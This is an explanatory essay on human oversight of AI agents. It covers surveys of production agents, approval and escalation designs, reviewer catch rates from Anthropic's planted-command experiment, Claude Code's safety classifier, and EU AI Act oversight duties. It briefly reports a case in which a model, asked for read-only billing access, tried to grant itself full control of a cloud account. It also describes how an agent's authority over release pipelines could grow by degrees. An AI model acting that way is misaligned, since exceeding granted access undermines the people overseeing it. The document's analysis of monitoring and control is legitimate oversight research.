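*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied working agents between April and November 2025. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that run an agent and a survey of people who build them, limited to answers about 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One such system prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

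The survey supports the same conclusion. Of the 60 systems with an answer on how many steps they ran before a person intervened, 68% ran at most 10 and 47% ran fewer than 5. Developers said they limited the steps because of the complexity of the work, the unpredictability of the model's plans and the waiting time. However, an intervention is not necessarily an approval, since a user's reply to a chatbot may also count.

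Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they treat the numbers as describing how practitioners work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, so some teams may now let agents run longer.

Automations that people share online contain far fewer checks. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform that lets people with little programming experience connect models to email, databases and other services. They traced the path from each model to any external action, such as sending a message. A person had to approve the action in only 2.78% of the templates. In 26.52%, the model's output led straight to the action, and in 41.80% it first passed through coded logic, such as a filter or a format check.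 The rest had no such path or could not be classified.

These templates are designs rather than records of runs, and many are demonstrations that a company would adapt before using. The count also misses some templates that leave control with a person without an approval step, such as those that save a reply as an email draft for someone to send. Still, anyone who copies a template that acts on its own will have to think of adding an approval step.

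People have mostly kept control of the rules for releasing software. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examines agents in the automated pipelines that test new code and release it to users. The agents write repairs and rerun tests, but none of the systems examined let an agent change the release policy or the approval steps without a person's consent. Barnes and colleagues chose these systems as illustrations and did not survey the field. They also worry that this boundary could move gradually. A company might let an agent write repairs, then edit the pipeline, and later adjust the threshold for cancelling a faulty release. Each extension could look reasonable, but together they would give the agent much of the authority meant to restrain it.

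### Approval, review and escalation

Approval before an action suits steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a public statement. In one n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe, a model improves a submitted text and the software sends the result to a reviewer by email or Slack. If the reviewer approves, the software publishes the text. A rejection leads to a separate branch. Any process that waits for a person also needs a rule for when nobody answers in time, and in this template the request then goes to a manager.

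In review afterwards, a person examines the result once the agent has finished, either every time or in a sample of cases. The reviewer can judge the work as a whole, but any harm may already have happened. Some teams limit that risk by not letting the agent change anything. One agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews investigates faults in a company's live systems but can only read from them, and engineers review its reports.

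With escalation, software lets routine cases through and sends doubtful ones to a person. Another n8n template has a model extract the supplier and the amount from a scanned invoice. Code then tidies the format, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records, and asks a person only when the result is ambiguous. These checks can miss errors that create no inconsistency. If the scan turned €7,800 into €1,800 on a new invoice, the checks might not flag it, and no person would see it.

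Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model rate its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-rated outputs and a random sample of the others. The sample is more useful for estimating the error rate than for catching errors. If 10,000 highly rated outputs contain 100 errors and experts check a random 5% of them, they will see about 5 of the errors, and the other 95 will go out. But they can estimate from the sample that about 1% of such outputs are wrong, which helps them decide whether to send more cases to people.

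| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined workflow with checkpoints | Developers, beforehand | Developers, by configuring the searches | Person, at each checkpoint | Code, after the last task |
| Approval before each action | Model proposes, person allows | Model, through the actions allowed | Person | Model, or the person |
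| Review of finished work | Model | Model, through its actions | Person, afterwards | Model |
| Escalation of doubtful cases | Model, within limits in software | Model, through its actions | Software for routine cases, person for doubtful ones | Model, unless software hands over to a person |

### What a reviewer adds to a long run

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, has an independent 2% chance of error at each, and fails if any error remains. Without review, it succeeds in 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of runs. If a reviewer checks every step and corrects 60% of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.8% per step and the success rate rises to 0.992⁵⁰, or 67%.

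If each check takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends 25 minutes on each run. Over 100 runs, that is about 42 hours of review for roughly 31 additional successes, or about 80 minutes per additional success.

Reviewing an agent's work every 10 steps instead of after every step can give about the same success rate with 5 reviews instead of 50, which may be part of the appeal of the short runs in Pan and colleagues' survey. Each block of 10 steps is free of errors 82% of the time. If the reviewer catches and fully corrects 60% of the faulty blocks, each block ends up right 93% of the time, and all five are right in 68% of runs. The calculation assumes that a reviewer spots a fault in ten steps of work as readily as in one, and that none of the ten steps did anything irreversible.

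Escalation can save time too. If an automated check flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct steps, and an average run has 1 error and 49 correct steps, the reviewer sees between 5 and 6 steps per run. With two minutes for each, the reviewer might catch 85% of the flagged errors, which is again about 60% of all the errors (0.7 × 0.85), in 11 minutes instead of 25. But more careful review can't catch the 30% of errors that the check fails to flag, because the reviewer never sees them.

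### Whether people catch that many

People who approve single steps may catch far fewer than 60% of errors. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many clicked without reading.

The approval rate alone does not prove this. If 2% of an agent's steps are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves the other 98%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently read some requests with care. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a mistake in it.

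Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew it only as a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

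With a catch rate of 13.6%, the 50-step agent would succeed 42% of the time instead of 67%. The reviewer would spend 42 hours on 100 runs to gain between 5 and 6 additional successes, or nearly 8 hours for each. With the tired reviewer's catch rate of 5%, the agent would succeed 38% of the time, barely more often than with no reviewer.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own projects. But the planted commands were obvious, and an agent's ordinary mistakes are often subtler. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less.

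Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it. Anthropic's experiment does not separate this bias from boredom or a habit of dismissing pop-up messages, but the decline over a session suggests that people who see dozens of harmless requests come to expect another. A more reliable agent would strengthen that expectation, since its errors would be rarer. Overreliance isn't universal, though. Physicians who consulted a model in diagnostic trials may instead have dismissed good advice.

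Many users turn off some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users allowed more autonomy as they gained experience.

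In August 2026, Anthropic made a form of escalation the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated classifier checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After a block, the model looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission each time. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier detected that the model was trying to assign a role with full control over the company's cloud account.

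The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands the testers saw, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic does not give the share of safe commands the classifier blocked in this test. That share matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Business customers using the classifier also submitted about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people review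 the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (Annex III). The Act divides the duties among the companies involved, such as a vendor that uses a general-purpose language model to build a system for ranking job applicants and an employer that buys it.

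| Party | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model and explain its capabilities and limits to system builders |
| Provider of the high-risk system | Vendor | Design the system for oversight, manage its risks and prove that it complies |
| Deployer | Employer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and respond to risks |

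Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the model developer must give the vendor enough information to understand the model and comply with the Act. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The article exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. It does not require the developer to oversee how anyone uses the model to rank applicants.

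The vendor has most of the technical duties. TechRound lists risk management, data governance and cybersecurity among the things a vendor must have assessed, and quotes the Commission as saying that providers remain responsible for a high-risk system "throughout its lifecycle".

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

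Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts another AI system to a high-risk purpose. According to the legal website Data Protection Report (2026), building an agent to sift CVs can be enough. An employer that built one from a general-purpose assistant would take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

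Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by Data Protection Report, human involvement also "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so the employer could not avoid the Act by having a recruiter confirm every ranking.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the package came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have taken effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

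The delay gives standards bodies time to specify what compliance involves, as Data Protection Report explains, and a company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply. The Commission had proposed to start the rules only once standards and guidance were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, so the duties may take effect before the standards are finished.

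### What Article 14 requires

The Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14, which the Omnibus left unchanged. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The degree of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

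The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
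- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

For the applicant-ranking system, this might mean that the vendor shows the evidence behind each ranking, warns about the kinds of CV the model tends to misread, and lets the recruiter change the order. The employer then has to choose recruiters who understand the warnings and have permission to act on them.

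Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each result. Approval, later review and escalation could all qualify if they suited the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

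A second person helps most when the first is already fairly good. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, together they catch 25%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, which would lower both combined rates.

The clause on automation bias requires only that people be able to remain aware of the tendency, not that they overcome it. A recruiter who knows that attention fades after 50 rankings may still have 100 more to finish before going home.

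### Answering for errors that nobody could see

The case for the Act's division of duties is that each party answers for what it controls. The model developer knows how the model performed in tests. The vendor determines what appears on the recruiter's screen, and the employer decides who does the checking, how long they have, and whether to use the system. A model cannot compensate a rejected applicant or appear in court. If no person or company had to answer for its output, an employer could save money by buying an unreliable system and blame the software when it went wrong. The required logs also give a regulator records to inspect, much as an enforced procedure helps a company prove that it ran a check.

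In November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group jointly recommended stronger testing and human oversight for AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

One objection to human oversight is that it can make people answerable for errors they had no realistic chance of detecting. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on companies, not on the recruiter who clicks "confirm", but a company may still blame the recruiter. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act calls for someone able to override the system without settling who that is, while workplaces penalise the person who overrides it. McClune also mentions that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs after using AI to do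 the grading. A check assigned to a person may therefore be done by AI once the volume is high enough.

A person who reviews one case at a time can't detect some errors. Suppose the ranking system rejects 6% of well-qualified applicants who have taken a career break and 3% of equally qualified applicants who have not. A recruiter who sees 50 applicants from each group would typically see about 3 rejections in the first and 1 or 2 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 5,000 applicants from each group, there would be about 300 and 150 rejections, which would make the pattern clear. The employer could find it by analysing its records, but the recruiter could approve every ranking in good faith without noticing it.

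A company can be in the same position as the recruiter. An employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a CV-sifting agent becomes answerable for a system whose inner workings it did not design. The Omnibus amended Article 25 to require the original provider in such cases to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this restriction would still be answerable for the system, but would have much less information about it.

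Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 already covers undetectable errors, because it requires systems that people can oversee effectively. If a trained recruiter with enough time cannot spot a type of error, the vendor's design is at fault. This reply is persuasive only if someone can establish whether oversight is effective, and there is no agreed way to do so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight, and for when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, as an unsolved problem. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

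Employers and vendors could test oversight more directly by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the assigned reviewers catch during an ordinary working day. If recruiters were catching only 5% of them by the afternoon, the employer would have evidence that the oversight does not work before a real applicant is harmed and a recruiter is blamed.
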